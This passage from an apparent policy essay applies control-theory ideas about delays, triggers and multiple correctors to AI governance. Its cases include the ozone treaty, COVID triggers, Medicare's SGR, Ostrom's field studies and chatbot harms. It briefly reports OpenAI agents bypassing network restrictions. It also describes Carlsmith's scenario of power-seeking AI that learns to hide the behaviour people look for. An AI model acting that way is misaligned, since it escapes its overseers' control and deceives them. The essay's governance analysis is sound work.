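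Recessions have also happened often enough for economists to estimate the usual effect of a tax cut or rate rise and how uncertain that estimate is. Brainard's formula uses both. Nobody has these numbers for a law that requires human review of automated decisions, because few such laws have been in force for long. Most recessions end within a couple of years even if the government responds badly, so the next government can learn from the mistake. If losing human influence leads to further loss, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, governments would have to get the correction roughly right without earlier attempts to learn from.

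## Responses set in advance: forecasts, triggers and automatic rules

Income tax steadies an economy during a slump without a new vote because legislators agreed on the response long before. Governments can also prepare for other problems by acting on a forecast, which is called feedforward, or by deciding in advance what action a particular measurement will trigger.

A good forecast removes the observation lag, and an early one gives people time to debate and prepare before the problem occurs. A trigger removes most of the decision lag, because people debate the response before it is needed. It can also remove much of the implementation lag if officials write guidance and hire inspectors before the trigger is met. But a trigger cannot take effect until the measurement it depends on is available, and neither method makes the correction work faster once it starts.

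In the insurance example, suppose legislators had passed the right to a human decision in advance, to apply as soon as a pattern of automated refusals appeared, and inspectors had been ready. That would have cut the delay from five and a half years to two. AI would have been deciding about 4 per cent of claims when the correction took effect, instead of 45 per cent.

In July 2020, the United Nations released about $5 million in Bangladesh when river forecasts crossed an agreed level, before the floods peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that households given about $53 were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. Flood forecasters can check their models against many past floods, but nobody has a comparable record for the loss of human influence.

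### A treaty that governments can tighten quickly

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, before scientists were certain that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that data released after the signing confirmed the link, so the treaty needed stricter limits almost at once. The drafters had prepared for this by requiring regular scientific assessments.

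The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also included a fast way to act on the results. Member governments can tighten the limits on any gas the treaty already covers by a decision at one of their meetings. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, without needing ratification by national parliaments, and it normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

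At a meeting in London in June 1990, governments used both the fast procedure and the ordinary one. Under the fast procedure, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. HMSO's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) records that the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months later. Governments also amended the treaty to cover more gases, using the ordinary procedure, which requires ratification. According to HMSO's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), that change took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting.

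In November 1992 governments brought the main CFC deadline forward again, to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that this decision also bound all members without ratification. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, the latest in 2018.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO (2026) reports that at the worst point of the 2025 Antarctic season, the amount of missing ozone was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, though any one season's figure depends partly on the weather. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so no voting procedure could have shortened the effect lag much.

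Governments still have to vote under the fast procedure, so it is not an automatic rule. They can also grant exemptions for uses they consider essential. The procedure worked partly because only a few companies made CFCs and they could sell substitutes. An AI law could copy it by letting a regulator tighten existing limits without new legislation, but a new kind of AI system might still require the slower route.

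### COVID-19 restrictions tied to hospital numbers

In early 2020, infections in many cities doubled about every three days, while a new infection took roughly two weeks to appear as a hospital admission. The limit derived earlier implies that a proportional corrector could tolerate a delay of only about four days at that growth rate. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) concludes that holding infections at a moderate level can fail because of delay, unstable growth and uncertainty, while strong and early suppression can work. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) proves for its model that restrictions based on delayed data become unstable if the delay is too long compared with the time people stay infectious.

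Masks and distancing slowed the epidemic's growth, which made triggers more practical. Yang, Sürer and colleagues designed a staged alert system for Austin, Texas (*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, 2021). It had four stages of restrictions, and the city moved between them when the weekly average of new hospital admissions crossed set levels. They compared it with other rules by simulating about a year of the epidemic in Austin 300 times under each rule.

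| Rule | Trigger for the strictest stage | Median days in that stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | More than 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Austin, two stages | More than 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| France | COVID-19 patients fill over 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard | More than 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

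The French rule produced longer lockdowns and a much higher risk to hospitals than Austin's four-stage rule. Beds fill up only after infections have been rising for some time, so the French restrictions came late and had to last longer. Intermediate stages also helped, since a rule with only two stages needed more than four times as many days in the strictest stage. This is consistent with Itkin's finding that sharp responses work badly when there is a delay. But Yang and colleagues tuned Austin's rule in the same model they used to compare the rules, which gave it an advantage.

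The trigger level also matters. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020), an earlier modelling study of Austin, found that an arbitrary trigger of 50 admissions a day would keep hospitals within capacity but require more than 150 more days of lockdown than the best rule. Triggers that were too loose let hospitals overflow in the model.

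Under Austin's system, intensive care for COVID-19 narrowly stayed within capacity in the winter of 2020–21. In October, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds available for COVID-19 patients from 331 to 200, and the system's designers lowered its triggers. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. With the original triggers, the city would have acted later and might well have run out of beds. By March, Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, although differences in age and income may explain part of that gap.

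In November 2021, Germany made a slower measurement, the seven-day hospitalisation rate, a central basis for restrictions, even though the final figures came out late and were partly flawed (*On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*). Officials counted each patient under the date when a health authority registered the infection, not the date of admission. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains that this added a second delay to the usual reporting delay.

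*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* points out that the first published figure therefore tended to be too low. A threshold applied to that figure would be triggered later than its designers intended, and the delay would probably be longest in a fast-rising wave, when many patients had not yet been counted. Statisticians responded with "nowcasts", estimates of what the latest figure would be once all the reports had arrived. Basing the trigger on a nowcast would have been a modest form of feedforward.

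### Medicare's automatic cut

In 1997 the US Congress adopted an automatic rule to control what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, spent on doctors. The rule, called the Sustainable Growth Rate, set a spending target that rose roughly in line with the economy and the number of patients. If total spending since 1996 went above the target, the next year's fees would fall for every doctor. *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report, counts 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 that overrode the cuts.

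The table shows some of the fee changes listed in CRS's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*.

| Period | Change under the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% |
| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
| January–February 2010 | −21.3% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |
| January–March 2014 | −20.1% | +0.5% |

Only the 2002 cut took effect. Congress postponed the later cuts without changing the target, so the excess spending kept accumulating and the cuts grew. Engineers call this windup. A controller that responds to the sum of past errors, as one of Phillips's corrections did, keeps adding to that sum while something blocks its action, then responds far too strongly when the block is removed.

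The postponed cuts also made the rule hard to abolish. Official budget forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen, so cancelling them counted as new spending. In July 2012 the estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years was $273 billion. Short postponements looked much cheaper, and some lasted only a month. *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015) reports that Congress repealed the rule in April 2015, just before a 21 per cent cut was due.

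The formula gave individual doctors little reason to cut back, because a surgeon who performed fewer operations faced the same percentage cut as one who performed more. Until 2010 the spending total also included drugs whose prices doctors did not control. But the rule may have held fees down somewhat. Most overrides froze fees instead of raising them, and doctors might have won bigger increases without the threat of a larger cut.

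### AI thresholds and pauses in late 2026

Existing and proposed AI rules differ in how much they leave to judgment when the moment comes.

| Instrument | Measurement and trigger | Action | Who can waive it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports | European Commission, if the developer shows the model lacks the presumed risk | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
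| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Company tests suggest a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| OpenAI's halt | A research model gained limited internet access | Stop training and evaluation | OpenAI | Pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capabilities; officials decide when to act | Limits on that growth | The government, by not using the power | None; not law |
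| Labour-market triggers | Unemployment or job losses above a chosen level | New taxes or income support | The legislature | None for AI |

A compute threshold is a form of feedforward, because a developer can count the operations before anyone has used the model. But the computing power used in training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to an estimate cited in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025). At that rate it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold meant for a few exceptional models may soon cover many ordinary ones. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, much as the ozone treaty's members can adjust their limits.

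Capability thresholds are closer to what people worry about, but they rely on the company's own tests and decisions. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had confirmed that the model crossed the threshold. But a company can change its own rule more easily than Congress could change Medicare's, and TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up.

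OpenAI said in November 2026 that a central system can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This almost eliminates one part of the implementation lag, but someone first has to recognise that the order is needed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, a two-month delay that a faster switch would not have shortened.

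The SAFE AI Act draft would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of software tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.3 months, it would grow about 18-fold in that time. Officials would also need to choose how to measure growth. By *TasteVal*'s figures, a limit of one doubling a year would be very strict if they measured AI research skill by the computing needed, but would have little effect if they used final scores.

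Ideas for protecting workers are less specific. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of economic policies, from training grants to taxes on computing, grouped by how severe AI's effects might be but not tied to a particular statistic. A Sahm-style rule could supply one, but AI might reduce hiring for years without causing the sudden rise in unemployment needed to trigger it.

The United States has already had this difficulty with its extended unemployment benefits. The main trigger switches them on when unemployment among insured workers is both high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as rising, so in December 2010 Congress let states compare it with an earlier year. A trigger for AI job losses would therefore need a fixed baseline, such as employment in occupations exposed to AI before 2023.

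### Where automatic rules fail, and possible remedies

A measurement used as a trigger can look healthy while the danger grows. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry* recommends rules that adapt as conditions change, and gives contingent capital as an example. These are bonds that turn into shares, or lose their value, when a bank's capital falls below a set level. Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of about 14 per cent at the end of 2022, twice the usual trigger of 7 per cent, but it collapsed the following March when customers withdrew their money.

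Kolt and colleagues would avoid this by giving regulators some freedom to decide what evidence counts, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. They note that the adaptation mechanisms in the EU AI Act and other frameworks do not specify what information should lead to a change, and on balance they see advantages in this. But that freedom also restores part of the decision lag, because companies can dispute whether the evidence is good enough. Austin instead kept a simple trigger and had experts check every week whether it still made sense.

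Companies can also manipulate a measurement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long each new system takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it, along with a rule stating which reviews must finish before the next step. They expect companies to manipulate both figures once they matter, for example by starting the building clock late. They therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep the original logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. A shared fund would pay the supervisor, so that no company could withhold the money in response to criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not establish that the measures would work. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea.

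Setting a low threshold for early action causes false alarms that disrupt safe work, but setting it too high lets danger through. Kolt and colleagues argue that when a risk spreads exponentially, the harm from delay multiplies, while the harm from early precautions often only adds up. They therefore want regulators to act on interim test results without waiting for conclusive studies. They also point out that the case for strong action can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, a lockdown does less good once a disease is widespread.

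This is a good argument for precautions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as an eleven-day pause in training. It is less convincing for a long ban on useful medical software, because the lost benefits might also grow each year. Repeated false alarms could make people ignore the next alarm. Graduated responses reduce both problems because a weak signal triggers only a modest restriction.

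Even an accurate trigger is useless if somebody waives the rule whenever following it becomes painful. Medicare's cuts fell on an organised profession, and each postponement made the next cut harder to accept. Smaller cuts would have been easier to enforce, and resetting the target after each override would have kept the postponed cuts from accumulating. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing every override, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. Their proposed agreement between AI companies would take effect only after enough had signed, so that no company would have to stop alone.

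Supervisors can be just as reluctant to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never used the strongest. They consider a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's pause meets their standard because it was actually used, although the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

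The last objection is that automatic rules take choices away from voters. The ozone treaty can bind a country to limits it voted against. In Austin, officials feared losing public trust, so they did not tell residents about the lower triggers already in place until admissions began to rise. A legislature can leave voters more control by setting the triggers in an open vote, giving them an expiry date and keeping the right to override them, but making the override easy brings back the problem Medicare had.

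Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules only move discretion to the people who define, measure and verify the trigger. If AI systems took over the measuring, an automatic rule could speed up the loss of human influence it was meant to prevent. But people can adopt a rule while they still have the power to do so, which is a strong reason to decide early if Kulveit and colleagues are right that this power will fade. Courts and inspectors would still have to enforce the rule, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens could stop funding enforcement.

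## Field studies: societies with many correctors

The invented insurance law took five and a half years to work. A similar real case moved faster, and journalists and patients acted before any legislature did. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Patients sued in July. In September 2024 California passed a law under which only doctors and other licensed professionals may deny care on medical grounds. It took effect in January 2025, 21 months after the story. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws that year.

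Most of the equations so far have one corrector with one delay. But in the Cigna case, journalists, patients and legislators each had their own information and worked at their own speed, and the company did not accept that anything needed correcting. An arrangement with many partly independent centres of decision is called polycentric. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the term to American cities in 1961, and added that only observation could show whether the centres in a particular city worked together as a system.

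### Police, canals and forests

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades making such observations. In the 1970s reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones to save money. Ostrom and her colleagues compared how departments of different sizes served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and others repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better across their measures. But the best size depended on the task. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, policing was more efficient where only a few organisations ran the radio communications and crime laboratories.

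In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation canals and the government runs others. Wai Fung Lam compared their condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end, and the harvests. The farmers' systems did better on all three, even after Lam allowed for environmental differences. Researchers found the same result when they expanded the data to 229 systems. The farmers met regularly, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since farmers who could not cooperate would probably not have kept a canal going for long.

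In forests, monitoring seems to matter more than ownership. Tanya Hayes compared 76 legally protected forests with 87 others and found no significant difference in vegetation density. Among 178 groups of forest users, however, those that monitored more had denser forests. But people may take more trouble to guard a healthy forest, so Tara Slough and colleagues tested monitoring in randomised trials in six countries, published in 2021. They introduced community monitoring of shared forests and water in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Monitoring reduced use of the resource only modestly.

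Ostrom also listed features that long-lived local institutions shared, such as clear boundaries, local monitors and penalties that start small. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of the list and found that about two-thirds supported it.

A single central corrector can miss what local people see. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists thought the northern cod stock was recovering because they relied on data from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the government ignored their doubts and set generous catch limits until the fishery collapsed. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) contrasts such cases with Maine's lobster fishery, where the fishers helped shape the rules and mostly obey them.

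They also say success is easier when people can monitor the resource cheaply, know one another and meet often, can keep outsiders away, and support enforcement. It also helps if the resource, the technology and the economy change at a moderate pace. Local institutions that have lasted for centuries often fail when change is rapid. AI meets few of these conditions. It spreads quickly, its users are mostly strangers, and nobody has a good measure of lost human influence.

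Ostrom's field studies measured how well institutions performed but not how quickly they responded, so the studies can't directly show whether having many correctors makes a late response less likely to overshoot. We can answer part of that question mathematically.

### Why it helps to spread out the delays

Suppose many correctors share the work that one corrector used to do. Their combined gain and average delay stay the same, but some act early and others late. Spreading out the delays in this way does not make a stable loop unstable. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, showed that it can also stabilize a loop that would be unstable with a single delay.

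In *Stability Analysis of A Single-Species Model with Distributed Delay*, Al-Darabsah (2023) calculated the exact limits for several kinds of spread in the delay of a population model. Near its balance point, the model behaves like the simple corrective loop, so the limits apply to gain multiplied by average delay. In the rows with stages, each response passes through several steps in turn, each taking a random time.

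| How the delays are spread | Highest gain × average delay | Highest gain per year if the average delay is two years |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| Evenly, from half the average to one and a half times the average | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Evenly, from zero to twice the average | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| Three random stages | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Two random stages | 4 | 2 |
| One random stage (exponential) | No limit | No limit |

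In the section on control theory, a single corrector with a gain of 1 per year and a delay of two years produced growing swings. If the same total gain is divided among many correctors whose delays are spread evenly from zero to four years, the swings die out.

An exponential spread removes the instability altogether. With an average delay of two years, 39 per cent of the response arrives within the first year and 8 per cent takes more than five. To see why no gain is too high, let y be the outdated picture of the problem that the correctors act on. It catches up with the real departure, x, over an average time T:

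dx/dt = −k·y

dy/dt = (x − y)/T

Trying solutions of the form e^(λt), as before, gives

Tλ² + λ + k = 0

The two values of λ add up to −1/T, and their product is k/T, which is positive. They are therefore either both negative real numbers or complex numbers with real part −1/(2T), and in both cases x returns to the target. If k is more than 1/(4T), x swings around the target as it returns. When T is two years, the size of these swings halves every 2.8 years, however strong the response.

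When correctors respond at different speeds, the early responders provide most of the stability. Meyer, Shao and colleagues (2007), in *Distributed delays stabilize neural feedback systems*, measured delays of 4 to 9 milliseconds in a brain circuit and then simulated the loop. Wider spreads of delays made the loop more stable, but they attribute this to the shorter delays in the mix rather than the spread itself. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* mentions counterexamples to the idea that a wider spread always helps. A society whose legislature takes six years to respond would therefore gain little stability by adding a commission that takes seven.

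If the problem grows by itself, the delay again has a limit. In Bernard's calculation, when the correctors' delays are spread exponentially, the average must be less than 1.44 doubling times, the same limit as for a single corrector. But the correctors no longer need to judge the strength of their response so carefully. When the delay and the doubling time are both two years, a single corrector's strongest workable response is only 67 per cent above its weakest, whereas with an exponential spread any response above the weakest works.

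### Correctors that copy or fight each other

Correctors that respond to the same outdated information act together like one strong, late corrector. If each regulator responds with a gain of 0.15 per year to information that is two years old, swings die out with five regulators but grow with six. Bernard's result does not help here, because it compares loops with the same total gain, and each added regulator raises the total.

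Regulators could easily end up in this position if they all waited for the same annual report or court ruling. Legislators who copy another state's law can skip much of the drafting and act sooner, but they also copy its mistakes, and the problem may have changed since the first state studied it.

Correctors may also disagree about the target. Suppose one group wants AI to decide 10 per cent of insurance claims and an equally strong group wants 70 per cent. If each pushes in proportion to its distance from its own target, the share settles at 40 per cent. If each keeps pushing harder for as long as it is dissatisfied, the conflict escalates until one side runs out of money or legal power and the other gets its way. Engineers avoid putting two controllers of this second kind in charge of the same quantity, but in politics this is often unavoidable. A large AI company can probably pay its lawyers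 for longer than a state agency can.

Regulated companies also adapt. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies will split or rename products to escape a strictly regulated category, or pass the risk to their customers. The harm that a regulator measures may then fall while another harm grows. Paz offers no data on how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to have correctors who watch different things. Patients who cannot get treatment, for example, will complain however the software is legally classified.

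### Fast, crude responses with slow, accurate ones

Electricity grids have several correctors that engineers designed to work together. When a power station fails, the frequency of the current falls across the network. In continental Europe, reserves at many plants add power within 30 seconds, in proportion to the fall. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly too low. Over the next few minutes, a slower controller identifies which area is short of power and brings the frequency back to 50 hertz. Operators then start other plants so that the fast reserves are ready for the next failure.

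The fast reserves can act before the cause of the failure is known, which leaves time for the slower controller to find it. In politics, a court order or a temporary suspension could contain a problem while a legislature studies it. Such crude responses will sometimes be wrong, so they should be easy to reverse.

Prompt corrections also have to be strong enough. In the invented insurance example, they would have to cancel about three-quarters of the growth in AI's share of claims before the law could work even in principle, and more than 90 per cent to leave the engineers' safety margin.

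If most of the correction is prompt, the rest can be very slow. For example, when four-fifths of it is immediate, the loop settles no matter how late the last fifth arrives, as long as the total gain is at least 1.67 times the growth rate.

### Who acted first on chatbots and children

Harm to young people who use chatbots is one of the better-documented cases of many correctors responding to AI.

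| Date | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A bereaved mother | Sued the chatbot company Character.AI, eight months after her son's suicide |
| May 2025 | New York State | Passed safeguards for AI companions, which applied from November |
| 14 August 2025 | Journalists | Reported that Meta's internal rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children |
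| 26 August 2025 | Bereaved parents | Sued OpenAI over their son's suicide in April |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission | Ordered seven companies to provide information |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California | Passed a law on companion chatbots, which applied from January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Insurance industry | Introduced standard wording to exclude generative AI from liability policies |
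| January 2026 | Kentucky's attorney general | Sued Character.AI |

Private lawsuits came first, probably because a family can sue with just a lawyer and doesn't need majority support. OpenAI introduced its parental controls 34 days after the second lawsuit, although officials and the press were also putting pressure on it. The controls were crude because they worked only if parents and teenagers linked their accounts.

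A trial is slower, but a court can examine whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Character.AI and Google settled the first case in January 2026, before a trial. The settlement may have been best for the family, but it left other families and companies without a ruling on liability to rely on.

Insurers can charge more for a risky product or refuse to cover it without proving that anybody was at fault. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI. A company without this cover has to pay for its own AI mistakes, which may make it more careful. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect how its customers use AI.

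Outside evaluators can act before anyone is hurt. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, well before any of these lawsuits, but it was studying whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, not how it talked to distressed teenagers. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and companies can redact the evaluators' reports, as Anthropic did with METR's.

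These correctors had unusually clear evidence of harm. The families knew whom they had lost and had records of the conversations, and politicians of both parties wanted to protect children. If a bank gradually replaces its loan officers with software, there may be no death to investigate and no date when the harm began. Responding to the loss of human influence might therefore take many years, rather than the months it took to respond to chatbots.

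### Federal pre-emption and competition between states

The US federal government can remove many state correctors at once through pre-emption, its power to override state law. It already does this in health insurance. Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims. These plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work, and a 1974 federal law generally exempts them from state insurance rules. California's law on denying care therefore does not protect many of the people it might seem to cover.

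In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those that protect children.

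Companies reasonably complain that fifty states could set fifty different targets. A strong federal law would also protect people in states that have passed nothing. But if it replaced the state laws, every state would have to wait for Congress to respond, whereas now some can respond sooner than others. If Congress blocked state laws before passing its own, neither would be in force for a while. A federal minimum that states could exceed would still let the faster states act early.

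A central rule can also displace cooperation. In an experimental game, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues asked Colombian villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting from a shared forest. After ten rounds, people in five villages could talk to each other. In five others, the researchers limited harvesting to the ideal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. Perhaps the rule led them to think more about the small risk of a fine and less about their neighbours. A weakly enforced federal AI law that replaced active state regulators could have a similar effect.

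Competition for investment can lead states to weaken correction even without federal intervention. In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill similar to Colorado's, arguing that the state would lose jobs, and companies' threats to leave contributed to Colorado's repeal of its law. California can resist this pressure more easily because its market is larger. In September 2025 it passed a safety law for developers of the most powerful models. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The similarity spares companies from conflicting rules, but both states will now depend heavily on developers' own reports of dangerous incidents, so the same omission could mislead both.

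Ostrom's police studies suggest dividing the work by task. Testing a powerful model, like running a crime laboratory, takes rare skills and expensive equipment, so a few national bodies could do the testing for everyone. Local officials are better placed to hear from patients and job applicants.

### Correction after an incident

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers how societies might respond if AI systems began to seek power against people's wishes. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might sign international agreements. A frightening enough failure could even lead to worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere, and people have so far refrained from human cloning.

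Carlsmith thinks these responses could well prevent a catastrophe, but describes several ways they could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures. Careful companies might lose business to reckless ones. More capable systems might learn which behaviour people are looking for and avoid it, so people would see fewer warnings as the danger increased. Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

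Gradual disempowerment might not produce an incident, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the correctors to weaken together, which would remove much of the benefit of having many. If a society has five correctors and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all five will fail together about once in 400 times. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that something disables all of them, such as a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, the chance that they all fail rises to just over 10 per cent, and adding more correctors of the same kind barely reduces it.

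How likely this is depends on where each corrector gets its power. A union depends on its members' work, so AI could weaken it directly. A court depends more on officials obeying its rulings, and a newspaper depends more on readers and advertisers. These institutions might weaken at different times, giving the stronger ones a chance to protect the others. The chatbot cases show no obvious sign that AI has weakened courts or attorneys general so far. Pre-emption could disable many state regulators much sooner, without AI replacing anyone. But the Senate's vote in July 2025 suggests those regulators have powerful defenders.

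The single-loop model still describes cases in which many correctors share one slow step. The EU has 27 member states to enforce its AI Act, but all of them have been waiting for the same technical standards, so having many enforcers has done little to shorten the delay. The model also applies when only one institution has the necessary power. Journalists and patients could put pressure on Cigna within months, but they had to wait for the legislature to give every Californian a legal right to a doctor's decision.
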